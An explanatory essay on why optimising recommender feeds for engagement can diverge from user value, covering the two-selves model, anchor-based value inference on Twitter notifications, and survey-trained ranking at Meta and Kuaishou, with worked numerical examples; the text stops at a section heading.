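*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers an explanation of why people might spend more time on a feed whose political tweets they want less, even if the platform only wants to benefit its users. The platform in the paper can observe only users' behaviour. It is compared to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

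Their model divides each user into two selves. The reflective self thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave.

The model needs four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
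- W is the value of what the user could have done instead in the same time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

In the first of a session's two parts, the reflective self wants to continue, and the user gains v − W from each item. Interest ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, or ten items if that probability is one in ten.

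After that, the user wants to leave but stays for as long as the impulsive self keeps responding. The probability of seeing at least one unwanted item is p, the probability of at least two is p², and so on. The average number of unwanted items is the sum p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). Each of them provides no value and costs the user W. Adding the two parts gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

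net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

Both formulas apply only when the net benefit is at least zero. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and can foresee what will happen, so if the expected net benefit is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

### When a longer session is worse

Suppose a ranking change adds A wanted items and B unwanted items to the average session, leaving v unchanged. The session gets longer by A + B, but the benefit changes by (v − W) · A − W · B. The longer session is better for the user only if

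A/B > W/(v − W)

If p is zero, no items are unwanted, so longer sessions always mean more benefit. If a change raises only p, all the additional items are unwanted, so longer sessions always mean less benefit.

For example, if W is 1 and v is 1.5, each wanted item brings a net gain of 0.5 and each unwanted item brings a net loss of 1. Lengthening a session then brings a net gain only if it adds more than two wanted items for every unwanted one.

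| | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Most moreish the user will accept | 0.90 | 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

Two of these changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 14. One raises the user's benefit from 5 to 7, and the other cuts it to 1. A platform that measures only session length would see the same improvement in both cases.

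If the platform can change only p, sessions are longest at p = 0.833, where the user gains nothing from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. If p rises any further, the user stops visiting. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse, with no warning in the session lengths.

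Session length can also stay the same when users benefit more. Its formula doesn't contain v, so if every wanted item became worth 2 instead of 1.5, the benefit at the starting point would double from 5 to 10 while the session stayed at 10 items.

Moreish content can be good for users, because they may also value it more on reflection. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user's benefit then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. A platform that starts with dull content would be right to make it more absorbing, but it couldn't tell from session length when to stop.

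The model shows how a gap between engagement and benefit can arise, but it doesn't estimate the size of that gap on Twitter. Milli and colleagues didn't record how long participants looked at each tweet, so their data can't provide values for p and q. The model omits replies, which Twitter's formula weighted heavily, although an angry reply may be as impulsive as reading one more tweet. It also leaves out habit by assuming that one session doesn't change what the user wants in the next, which is one way it differs from economists' models of addiction.

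### What it costs to steer the algorithm

The users in this model never try to change what the platform shows them. Real users sometimes do, for example by scrolling quickly past a post they don't want to see again. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how demanding this is for them. In its model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement and infers the user's type from their choices.

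One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose the singer's songs keep her listening for ten minutes on average and calm music for four. If she accepts whatever the service offers, it has no reason to choose calm music. Calm music produces more listening only if she accepts the singer's songs less than 40% of the time, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. Each time she refuses, she also misses a song she would have somewhat enjoyed. Getting calm music this way is harder if other listeners do want the singer, because the algorithm has to tell her apart from them.

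Steering therefore means giving something up now for better recommendations later, which is worthwhile only if she cares enough about the future. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon, the minimum distance they must look ahead for steering to be worthwhile. Users who look less far ahead end up serving the algorithm's objective instead of their own. The horizon can be long, but a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings no reward and only shows dislike, can shorten it considerably. Such a click lets users express their preferences without giving up the session.

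The "not interested" button looks like such a signal, but it works only if the platform responds to it strongly enough. Shirali assumes an algorithm that accounts for users' strategies and responds optimally. But studies that Milli and colleagues cite found that, in practice, users with such controls often still struggle to make recommendations match their stated preferences.

### Why impulsive behaviour may dominate the data

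Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, applies the distinction between impulsive and reflective behaviour to whole platforms. She defines functional misalignment as a structural mismatch between the predictable behaviour an algorithm optimises for and what people want, need or value. She calls it functional because the system is working as its designers intended.

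Lerman argues that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more consistent from person to person. In the weighted sum, a prediction affects the order of posts only if it varies from post to post. Suppose a model can't tell which posts a user will later be glad to have read, so it predicts a 5% chance for every post. With a weight of 20, this prediction adds one point to every score and leaves the order unchanged. If the same model can predict angry replies well, those predictions will vary and help decide the ranking, even with a smaller weight. A platform could therefore give considered judgements a large weight and still rank posts mostly by predicted impulsive reactions.

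She adds that the feedback loop between users' behaviour and the training data magnifies the effect. Her evidence includes MusicLab, an experiment in which people rated and downloaded songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs became dominant, and which ones varied widely between identical versions of the site. A song's quality, as measured in a control group, was a poor guide to its popularity. The site didn't personalise anything, so even a simple popularity ranking can make early luck look like preference.

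The argument is weaker where Lerman extends it to society. She attributes political polarisation and poor adolescent mental health partly to functional misalignment, but she presents no new data and acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the mental health problems. The Twitter results also give some reason to doubt that ranking by considered preferences would reduce polarisation. When participants had time to think about each tweet, they still chose attacks on their opponents and removed much of what those opponents wrote.

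### The case for trusting behaviour

Many economists would trust what the Twitter users did more than what they told researchers. Survey answers can predict behaviour poorly, and respondents may say what they think sounds good. Someone who enjoys a furious political argument might not admit it, even to themselves. In Twitter's own randomised tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. Users could also switch to the chronological timeline if they preferred it.

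A general tendency to give flattering answers wouldn't explain the results, because participants rated tweets from both timelines without seeing them as separate lists. The bias would have to apply specifically to angry or hostile tweets. That is possible, but participants' other answers don't suggest much embarrassment. They asked for tweets attacking the other side and rejected many tweets from that side, although claiming to welcome civil disagreement would probably have sounded better.

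The evidence that people misjudge their feeds as a whole is better. In Epstein and colleagues' study of X, participants thought that the ranking slightly favoured their own values, with average perceived correlations of 0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats. The measured correlations were negative for both groups. This is a reason to distrust answers to general questions about a feed, but it is weaker evidence about whether people can judge a single tweet.

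Continued use of the ranked timeline is also compatible with the survey answers. Participants liked the ranked timeline slightly more overall, so they had some reason to keep it even if they disliked the political tweets it showed. Choosing between two complete feeds doesn't let users express a preference about only one part of them.

In the two-selves model's numerical example, a user whose feed is very moreish still gains 1 from each visit and keeps coming back, although a less moreish feed would give them 5. Returning shows that the app is better than nothing, but it doesn't show that its ranking is the best available. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that people whom experimenters induced to stop using social media didn't seem less happy, and some seemed happier.

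Despite this reply, retention is still of some use as a measure. Users differ in what else they could do with their time, so as a feed becomes harder to stop using, some will leave sooner than others. A platform with millions of users could detect those departures in a long enough test, but it would learn mainly about the people closest to leaving and could miss a large loss of benefit to everyone else.

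A harder objection is that the model assumes the reflective self is right. A person who planned to read for ten minutes and stayed for thirty may have enjoyed the extra twenty, and it isn't obvious that the earlier plan should count for more. Behavioural data can't settle that. But there is some evidence that platforms could respect stated preferences without losing much engagement. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving posts hostile to political opponents further down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much those people liked and shared posts.

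Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a little information beyond session length could help a platform work out what kind of content it has. In the example, two feeds produced sessions of 14 items, with benefits of 1 and 7. People stayed longer than they wanted in 80% of sessions with the very moreish feed and in none with the other. The platform could tell the feeds apart by asking people whether they had stayed longer than they wanted, but only if they answered honestly.

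## Twitter: inferring value from many actions

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) proposed a way to infer value from users' actions without anyone choosing a weight for each one. Smitha Milli, who later led the study of Twitter's timeline, was an intern at Twitter when she and her co-authors tried the method on the company's push notifications, such as an alert that an account has tweeted after a long silence. They treated value as a hidden quantity and used one rare action, pressing a "See less often" button, to work out how strongly the other actions indicate it.

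### Measuring something nobody can observe

The approach comes from measurement theory, which social scientists use to study things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain its terms for computer scientists in *Measurement and Fairness*. They call the thing being measured a construct, and the rule or model that turns observable data into a measurement of it an operationalisation. Income, for example, is a simple operationalisation of socioeconomic status, but it understates the status of a wealthy artist who earns little.

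One of their examples is much like the problem of ranking posts by predicted replies. American healthcare providers used software to pick patients for programmes offering extra care. The construct was how much a patient would benefit. The designers assumed that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and used future costs to stand for needs. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs. Even more accurate cost predictions would therefore have understated how much care they needed. Black patients made up only 18% of the patients one such model selected.

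A measurement is reliable if it stays the same when the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. A measurement has construct validity to the extent that it captures what it is supposed to. Milli, Belli and Hardt take five kinds of evidence for validity from the standard handbook on educational and psychological testing and apply them to recommendations.

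| Kind of evidence | What a platform would check |
| --- | --- |
| Content | Whether the actions it records are rich enough to express value |
| Cognitive processes | Whether people take each action for the reason the designers assume |
| Internal structure | Whether the actions relate to value, and to each other, as expected |
| Relations with other variables | Whether the measure predicts survey answers, and doesn't depend on, say, an author's race |
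| Consequences | Whether more users complain or leave once the platform ranks by it |

These checks are possible only once someone has said what the measure is for. An engineer can give replies a weight of 10 without saying whether that is because people value the posts they reply to, because replies are rare, or because replies bring users back. Someone who sets out to measure value has to make a claim that other people can test, such as "people don't value the notifications on which they press 'See less often'".

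### Using one rare button as an anchor

Let V be 1 if the user valued a notification and 0 if not. Twitter's logs contain clicks, likes and replies, but not V. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning back from evidence to its cause, gives the probability the platform wants:

P(V = 1 | actions) = P(actions | V = 1) · P(V = 1) / P(actions)

The denominator is how often users take that combination of actions, which can be estimated from the logs. The researchers set P(V = 1), the overall share of notifications that users value, to 0.5, and argue that this choice matters little because it only rescales the results. P(actions | V = 1) is difficult to estimate because nobody knows which notifications users valued.

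The method fills that gap with an anchor, an action whose relation to value the designer is willing to state outright. For Twitter, the researchers assumed that P(V = 1 | "See less often") is exactly zero. They also needed three assumptions about how the anchor behaves:

- Whatever else users have done, they press the button at different rates depending on whether they valued the notification.
- Pressing the button doesn't influence any other recorded action. It is usually the last thing a user does with an item.
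- Once a user has pressed it, the steps that led to the button reveal nothing more about whether they valued the notification.

Finally, the designer draws a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. By leaving out an arrow, the designer assumes there is no direct effect. In Twitter's network, arrows ran from value to nearly every action, and from opening a notification to actions that require opening it first.

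### An example with likes and replies

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Twitter sends 200,000 notifications and users press "See less often" on 1,000 of them. Suppose also that only value affects whether someone presses. If users valued half the notifications, all 1,000 presses came from the 100,000 they didn't value. Users therefore press the button on 1% of the notifications they don't value, so each press represents 100 unvalued notifications.

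| What the user did | Notifications | Presses | Implied unvalued | P(V = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither liked nor replied | 156,500 | 865 | 86,500 | 0.45 |
| Liked only | 25,000 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.80 |
| Replied only | 10,000 | 80 | 8,000 | 0.20 |
| Liked and replied | 8,500 | 5 | 500 | 0.94 |

A reply on its own lowers the probability of value from 0.45 to 0.20, perhaps because many such replies are angry. A reply that accompanies a like raises it from 0.80 to 0.94. A weighted sum of the two actions can't reproduce both effects, because the weight on replies would have to be negative in one case and positive in the other.

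The last column follows from a short formula:

P(V = 1 | actions) = 1 − (press rate after those actions) / (press rate when V = 0)

For a reply alone, this is 1 − 0.8%/1%, or 0.20. In this simplest case, ranking combinations of actions by value is the same as ranking them by how rarely people press the button after them. If people press the button more than 1% of the time after some action, the formula gives a negative "probability", which means that at least one assumption is false.

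A platform could score its past notifications this way and train a model to predict the score for new ones. The judgement about value would then be part of the training objective, as it is in YouTube's watch-time method.

### What Twitter's data produced

The researchers fitted three versions of the network to three days of notification data. The table shows selected results for P(V = 1) after each action, averaged over the user's other actions. In their main results, they replaced the negative values with zero.

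| Action | Value affects everything, no other arrows | Required steps added | Full model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn off phone notifications | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Click in the notifications tab | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open from the phone's home screen | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watch a video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Like | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
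| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Stay more than 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first version fails badly, giving a click an impossible probability of −1.194. By the formula above, that means people who clicked then pressed the button about 2.2 times as often as they would have if they had valued none of the notifications they clicked. The second version gives mostly possible probabilities, but most actions still fall below the starting probability of 0.5 and so count as evidence against value.

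This happened because users were more likely to press "See less often" after looking at the tweet, although they could press it without opening the notification. The full model has arrows from clicking and opening to the button, so it compares users who looked at the tweet with others who also looked. With that correction, every action except turning off notifications counts as evidence that the user values the tweet.

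The full model also accounts for combinations of actions. Spending a lot of time in the app after opening a notification from the home screen gives a probability of 0.906, compared with 0.685 for opening alone. Spending the same time after a click in the notifications tab gives 0.641, no higher than a click alone. This makes sense because people who click in the tab are already using Twitter, so the notification didn't bring them there.

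Milli, Belli and Hardt count these patterns as evidence from internal structure, the only one of the five kinds of evidence they report. It is fairly weak evidence. They added the extra arrows after seeing results that looked wrong, so it isn't surprising that the corrected results looked right. Their expectations were also loose enough to allow some odd findings. The paper's first example of engagement without value is an angry reply, yet a reply scores almost as high as a like, and staying for 20 seconds scores higher than both. The perfect score for quoting means nobody in the data both quoted a tweet and pressed the button. People also quote tweets to mock them, so the score may only reflect how rare the two actions are.

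The scores for clicking and opening depend on a further assumption. Because these actions now affect the button, the button alone can't establish how they relate to value. The researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose users click 3% of random notifications and 5% of chosen ones. Under that assumption, they click 3% of the notifications they don't value and 7% of those they do, so the probability that they value a notification they click is 7/(7 + 3), or 0.70. If users actually valued a fifth of the random notifications, the same click rates would give 0.83.

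The researchers call this step a heuristic that needs care. If Twitter's algorithm had been optimised for clicks, its notifications would get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value. The value measure would then contain some of the bias towards engagement that it was meant to remove.

The researchers deliberately don't report whether the method increased engagement, because if value and engagement differ, a rise in engagement can't show that the measure of value is right. That is reasonable, but they also don't compare V with survey answers or report what happened when users received notifications ranked by it. Their evaluation amounts to a qualitative judgement that the numbers mostly look sensible.

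### Who presses the button, and why

The method depends on the claim that nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value. But a person can value a notification and still want fewer like it. Someone might also press the button to steer future recommendations, like the listener in Shirali's model who turns down songs she would have enjoyed. Milli, Belli and Hardt rejected likes as an anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. They call for research into why users take each action, but report none on "See less often", their own anchor.

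Facebook had already found that people used a similar button for different reasons. Tas and Wang (2015), two of its engineers, explained in *A Better Understanding of “Hide”* that some users hid almost every post in their feeds, even after liking or commenting on it. Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed because some people were using it like email*, citing a report in Slate, said that 5% of users did 85% of the hiding, and that some of them were marking posts as read. Facebook began giving those users' hides less weight. A year earlier, it had made the opposite adjustment for people who rarely hid anything. According to Facebook's *Listening to People’s Feedback to Show Better Ads* (2014), it began treating even a small chance that such a person would hide an ad as a reason not to show it.

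Because an anchor is rare, a few presses with a different meaning can greatly distort the estimates. In the invented example, suppose some users treat "See less often" as an archive button and press it on 200 more of the notifications they liked without replying. Those 200 are one in a thousand of all notifications. Presses in the "liked only" row rise from 50 to 250. With 1,200 presses in total, each press now stands for about 83 unvalued notifications. The estimated probability that users valued the notifications in that row falls from 0.80 to 0.17, although their opinions haven't changed.

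In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% didn't know that its "Not interested" button existed (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*). The method still works if knowing about the button is unrelated to what people do with notifications, because the low press rate is then the same for every action. But suppose people who reply know the app better, and press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value instead of 1%. The 80 presses in the "replied only" row would then represent 4,000 unvalued notifications, and the correct probability would be 0.60, not 0.20.

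Correcting for such differences is hard. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) compared randomised experiments on Twitter with estimates based on users who had chosen a setting for themselves. In three of the four comparisons, the estimates based on users' choices pointed in the wrong direction. The study didn't test "See less often", but users also choose whether to press it.

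One response is to let the meaning of an action vary from person to person. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022), Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues observe that the same signal can express satisfaction in one user and dislike in another, so they learn a separate interpretation for each. Earlier versions of interaction-grounded learning assumed that feedback depends only on the hidden reward. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) drops that assumption and proves that learning is still possible under certain conditions.

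### What the designer still decides

The method is easier to keep up to date than hand-set weights like those X published. When Twitter made videos play automatically, watching one presumably became weaker evidence of interest. Engineers using a weighted sum would have to notice the change and choose a new weight, whereas those using an anchor can refit the model to new data, as long as the button still means what it did before.

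Somebody still has to choose the anchor and the arrows. These choices define value, and the data can't show which definition a platform ought to prefer. If the anchor were the "report" button, V would mean something closer to "not offensive". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests treating the accounts people choose to follow as a sign of long-term preference, which would give V another meaning.

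Some things that people value may have no anchor. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) points out that a person may want public debate to support democracy but never get the chance to take an action that expresses this. In measurement theory terms, a measure built from clicks and buttons then lacks content validity, however carefully its designers choose the anchor.

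Milli herself returned to weighted sums. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, note that designers find weights easier to interpret and adjust, and that automated methods typically ignore creators' attempts to game the ranking. The paper derives the best weights for users in a simplified model:

weight ∝ value-faithfulness / variance

An action's value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to take it on a high-value item than on a low-value one. Its variance is the noise in the platform's predictions of that action. If one action is half as value-faithful as another but its predictions have a quarter of the variance, it should get twice the weight.

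They tested the rule on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017, using the "love" reaction as a simple anchor and measuring each other reaction's faithfulness by its correlation with "love". The resulting weights produced more value, by that definition, than Facebook's own weights or weights that ignored noise. They also put less misinformation and more links to better-quality websites at the top. These results are more informative because the definition of value included neither misinformation nor website quality. But important bad news rarely attracts "love", so using that reaction as the anchor probably undervalues such news.

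*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites the anchor method and replaces the single hidden value with two, enrichment and temptation. It estimates both by combining behaviour with explicit feedback, including feedback about what users could be doing instead. Researchers can also test a measure of value by comparing it with other evidence. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that viewers' questionnaire answers correlated strongly with their later behaviour, and treats this as evidence of validity. However, behaviour in recommendation is often a measure that nobody has properly validated, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with such a measure can give a false sense of security.

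None of this work has replaced optimising for clicks, viewing time or likes, which *Behavior Latticing* (2026) still describes as standard practice.

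## Facebook Reels: training on survey answers

A platform can ask people about a video and train a model on their answers, instead of inferring value from a rarely used button. In January 2026 Meta described doing this for Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos, with a model called the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model. Facebook and YouTube had already used predicted survey answers in ranking for years, but Meta published more figures about this model than either company had about its earlier ones, including how often its predictions are right and the results of a test on more than 10 million users.

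### From an answer to a prediction

Each day Meta asks users in a random sample of viewing sessions one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. This produces thousands of answers. Engineers reweight them to correct for who was asked and who answered, then reduce the five-point scale to two outcomes, match or no match, though Meta doesn't say which scores count as a match. Using two outcomes removes some noise, since one person's 4 may be another's 5, but it also discards the difference between mild and strong interest.

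Thousands of answers a day are far too few to train a ranking model of the size Meta uses, so UTIS is a small layer on top of the main model. It takes the main model's predictions and features describing the user's behaviour and the video's content, and learns which combinations of these go with a good survey answer.

Suppose the main model predicts that someone will watch a prank video to the end but won't like it or follow its creator. It predicts less viewing time for a woodworking video but a fair chance of a follow. If videos with the first pattern of predictions have usually received low survey ratings and those with the second have usually received high ones, UTIS will score the woodworking video higher.

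UTIS also has to give two videos the same score if their inputs are the same, however differently people would rate them. Meta describes the approach as "directly leveraging user feedback", which is true of the few videos that people rate. For the others, the system estimates the answer, largely from predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that at several platforms the same survey model performed differently across subjects, such as cats and politics, and across users. Those platforms might need to collect extra answers where their models are weak.

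### Where the score enters the ranking

UTIS runs alongside the main model in the last stage of ranking, and its score is another input to what Meta calls the "final value formula". Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest move down. The system still uses watch time and likes.

Meta hasn't published the size of the boost. But a team of its researchers, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, published the rule they used for a similar survey model on a large video feed. Let p be the predicted probability of a favourable answer. The rule is

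final score = base score + α, if p is above 0.76

final score = base score − β · (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

and the score stays the same in between. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would really get favourable answers, and the lower one so that 60% of those below it would get unfavourable ones. A video at 0.77 gets the same boost as one at 0.99, whereas a video at 0.18 loses twenty times as much as one at 0.37. The paper doesn't give values for α and β, so it isn't possible to work out how far a video moves.

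Meta also uses UTIS earlier, when it gathers candidate videos. It reorders the interests it has inferred for each user, then looks for more videos that match the top ones. It also trains larger retrieval models to reproduce UTIS's predictions, a technique called knowledge distillation. This matters because the value formula can only reorder videos that retrieval has found, so a boost can't help a video about an obscure hobby if it never becomes a candidate. But the retrieval models also learn UTIS's mistakes as if they were people's answers.

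### What the accuracy figures mean

Meta compared UTIS with an earlier rule for guessing users' interests. Such rules look at a user's past engagement with predefined clusters of content, so they can easily get caught in a feedback loop with the ranking, according to the accompanying research paper's abstract in the programme of RecSys, a recommender-systems conference (*Wednesday Poster Session*).

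| Measure | Definition | Earlier rule | UTIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | Of the videos predicted to match, the share that users said did match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Of the videos that users said matched, the share predicted to match | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | Of all predictions, the share that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

These figures are enough to calculate something Meta doesn't report, which is how often users said that a video matched. Let m be that share, P the precision and R the recall. The model misses (1 − R) · m of the videos and wrongly predicts a match for R · m · (1 − P)/P of them. Those are all its errors, so

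1 − accuracy = m · [(1 − R) + R · (1 − P)/P]

The earlier rule's figures give m = 0.405/1.032 = 0.392, and UTIS's give m = 0.285/0.724 = 0.394. These values are close, which suggests that Meta tested both on the same answers and that about 39% of the rated videos counted as matches. For every 1,000 rated videos, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Earlier rule | UTIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
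| Matches it predicted | 178 | 260 |
| Matches it missed | 215 | 133 |
| Wrongly predicted to match | 190 | 152 |
| Correctly predicted not to match | 417 | 455 |

A model that always predicted "no match" would be right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule. Choosing videos at random would give a precision of about 39%. The earlier rule was only 9 points better than that, and UTIS is 24 points better. This is a real improvement, but over a weak baseline, and more than a third of the videos UTIS predicts will match don't. Meta's post doesn't compare UTIS with the main model's own predictions of likes or watch time, so it doesn't show how much the survey answers add to them.

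Some accounts of these results are wrong. Social Media Today reported that Meta's alignment with users' interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%. The first number is precision and the second is accuracy, so the comparison implies a gain of about 23 points, when precision rose by 15 and accuracy by 12. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports each measure correctly in its body, but its summary compares 48.3% precision with 71.5% accuracy. Endigest, a site that publishes AI-written summaries of engineering articles, applied the 48.3% to "traditional signals like watch time and likes", but the figure describes only the earlier rule. UTIS takes predictions of users' actions as inputs, so engagement data helped produce the better result.

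### Who answers

Meta chooses at random who sees the question, but users decide whether to answer it. If enthusiastic users answer more often, the model learns mostly from them.

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper by TikTok engineers, describes the standard correction. The engineers train a second model to predict the probability that a user who sees a survey will submit it. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before. They then weight each answer in inverse proportion to that probability, so an answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding counts four times as much as one from someone with a 4% chance.

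Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 heavy users and 10,000 light users about a video. The video matches the interests of 70% of the heavy users and 40% of the light ones, so the true average is 55%.

| | Answers | "Match" answers | Weight per answer | Weighted matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy users (4% respond) | 400 | 280 | 25 | 7,000 |
| Light users (1% respond) | 100 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |

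The raw answers give an estimate that 64% of people had a match (320 of 500). Weighting the answers gives the correct figure, 55% (11,000 of 20,000).

The correction works only if, within each group, people were equally likely to respond whether or not they had a match. Suppose that 1.5% of the light users with a match responded, but only about 0.67% of those without one. The platform would still get 100 answers from light users, but 60 of those users would now report a match. The weighted estimate would be 65%, no better than the raw figure in the first case, and the platform couldn't detect the error from its records.

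Statisticians call this nonignorable nonresponse, which *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) examines in American election surveys. Its correction moved the answers to one question only modestly, but the paper presents its life satisfaction results as an illustration of how sensitive such findings are to who responds. A question about whether someone enjoyed a video could easily have the same problem, since bored viewers have less reason to stop and answer.

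Bakhshi and colleagues weighted the survey answers so that respondents closely matched the wider group in age, region, time on the platform and level of activity. This rules out a bias towards long-standing users, for example, but people who liked the video may still be over-represented. Meta says its remaining work on UTIS includes reducing bias in how it samples and delivers surveys.

### Kuaishou's separate path for answers

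Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video app, gets at most one questionnaire answer per 10,000 video views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, which Kuaishou engineers published in January 2026, reports that the app attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of views and that users click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires.

Kuaishou's questionnaire lets people answer "Are you satisfied with this video?" with satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. It appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Kuaishou wanted people to judge videos they had seen, but the rule leaves out videos that people swipe away at once, which probably include many of those they like least. Meta's researchers showed their surveys whether or not the person had skipped the video.

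If Kuaishou simply added the answers to its ordinary training data, the far more numerous records of behaviour would swamp them. The engineers therefore gave the answers a small set of parameters of their own, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adjusts a large network by adding a few small matrices to it. The main model can use what these extra parameters have learned, but only questionnaire answers can change them. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

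total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ · questionnaire loss + λ₂ · alignment loss

The first two work on pairs of videos. If the model gives the better video a score of a and the worse one a score of b, the loss for that pair is

loss = log(1 + e^(b − a))

which is 0.13 when the better video leads by 2 points, 0.69 when they tie and 2.13 when it trails by 2. In the behaviour loss, the better video is the one that the user's actions favoured. In the questionnaire loss, it is the one that got the better answer, and this loss trains a separate satisfaction network.

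The alignment loss uses the answers to train the main model. Kuaishou adapted it from direct preference optimisation, a method of training language models on people's choices between two responses. The loss pushes the main model to score whichever of two videos got the better answer higher. The push is slightly stronger when the main model separates the two videos less clearly than the satisfaction network does.

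Kuaishou's app uses only the main model's score to build someone's feed. In Meta's system, the survey prediction is a separate term in the value formula, so engineers can change its influence directly. Kuaishou's engineers would have to change λ₁ or λ₂ and wait for the model to retrain.

They found that raising λ₂ improved the rankings up to a point and then made them worse, even though they judged the rankings by questionnaire answers. Their explanation is that too much emphasis on the answers weakens what the model learns from behaviour. If so, watch time and likes carry information about satisfaction that the few available answers can't replace.

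A follow-up from Kuaishou, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), relies even more on behaviour. Predictions of different actions often conflict, as when a video ranks near the top for watch time and near the bottom for likes. The model estimates how uncertain each of its scores is, and training gives more weight to pairs involving videos with conflicting signals. This requires no additional survey answers. The paper reports that the method improved two existing ranking models and brought rankings closer to users' questionnaire answers, which were used to check what the method had learned from behaviour.

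### The live tests

Both companies tested their systems on real users. Meta doesn't say how long its test ran. Kuaishou's test ran for seven days in two parts of its app, using 5.1% of traffic. A dash means the company reported no such figure.

| Change compared with the existing ranking | Meta | Kuaishou, first setting | Kuaishou, second setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High ratings, or "satisfied" | +5.4% | +0.93% | +0.53% |
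| Low ratings, or "dissatisfied" | −6.84% | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Total engagement | +5.2% | – | – |
| Watch time | – | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | – | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Integrity violations | −0.34% | – | – |
| Retention | Improved, no figure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The effect sizes aren't comparable across companies, because the companies asked different questions and measured engagement differently. Meta doesn't define "total user engagement" or give margins of error. If its high ratings are the same answers that counted as matches in the offline test, and the 5.4% is a relative change, high ratings would have risen from about 39% of answers to about 41%.

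Because the same question supplied both the training data and the test, better ratings show that each system did what its engineers trained it to do, but not that the question was a good one. Meta's fall in integrity violations (content that breaks its rules) is more independent evidence, although the fall was small.

Engagement and ratings rose together in both tests, so neither company had to choose between them. Facebook did have to choose when it changed how it ranked posts that users considered "bad for the world", and it weakened that change to keep the number of visits from falling.

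### Return visits as the test of a question

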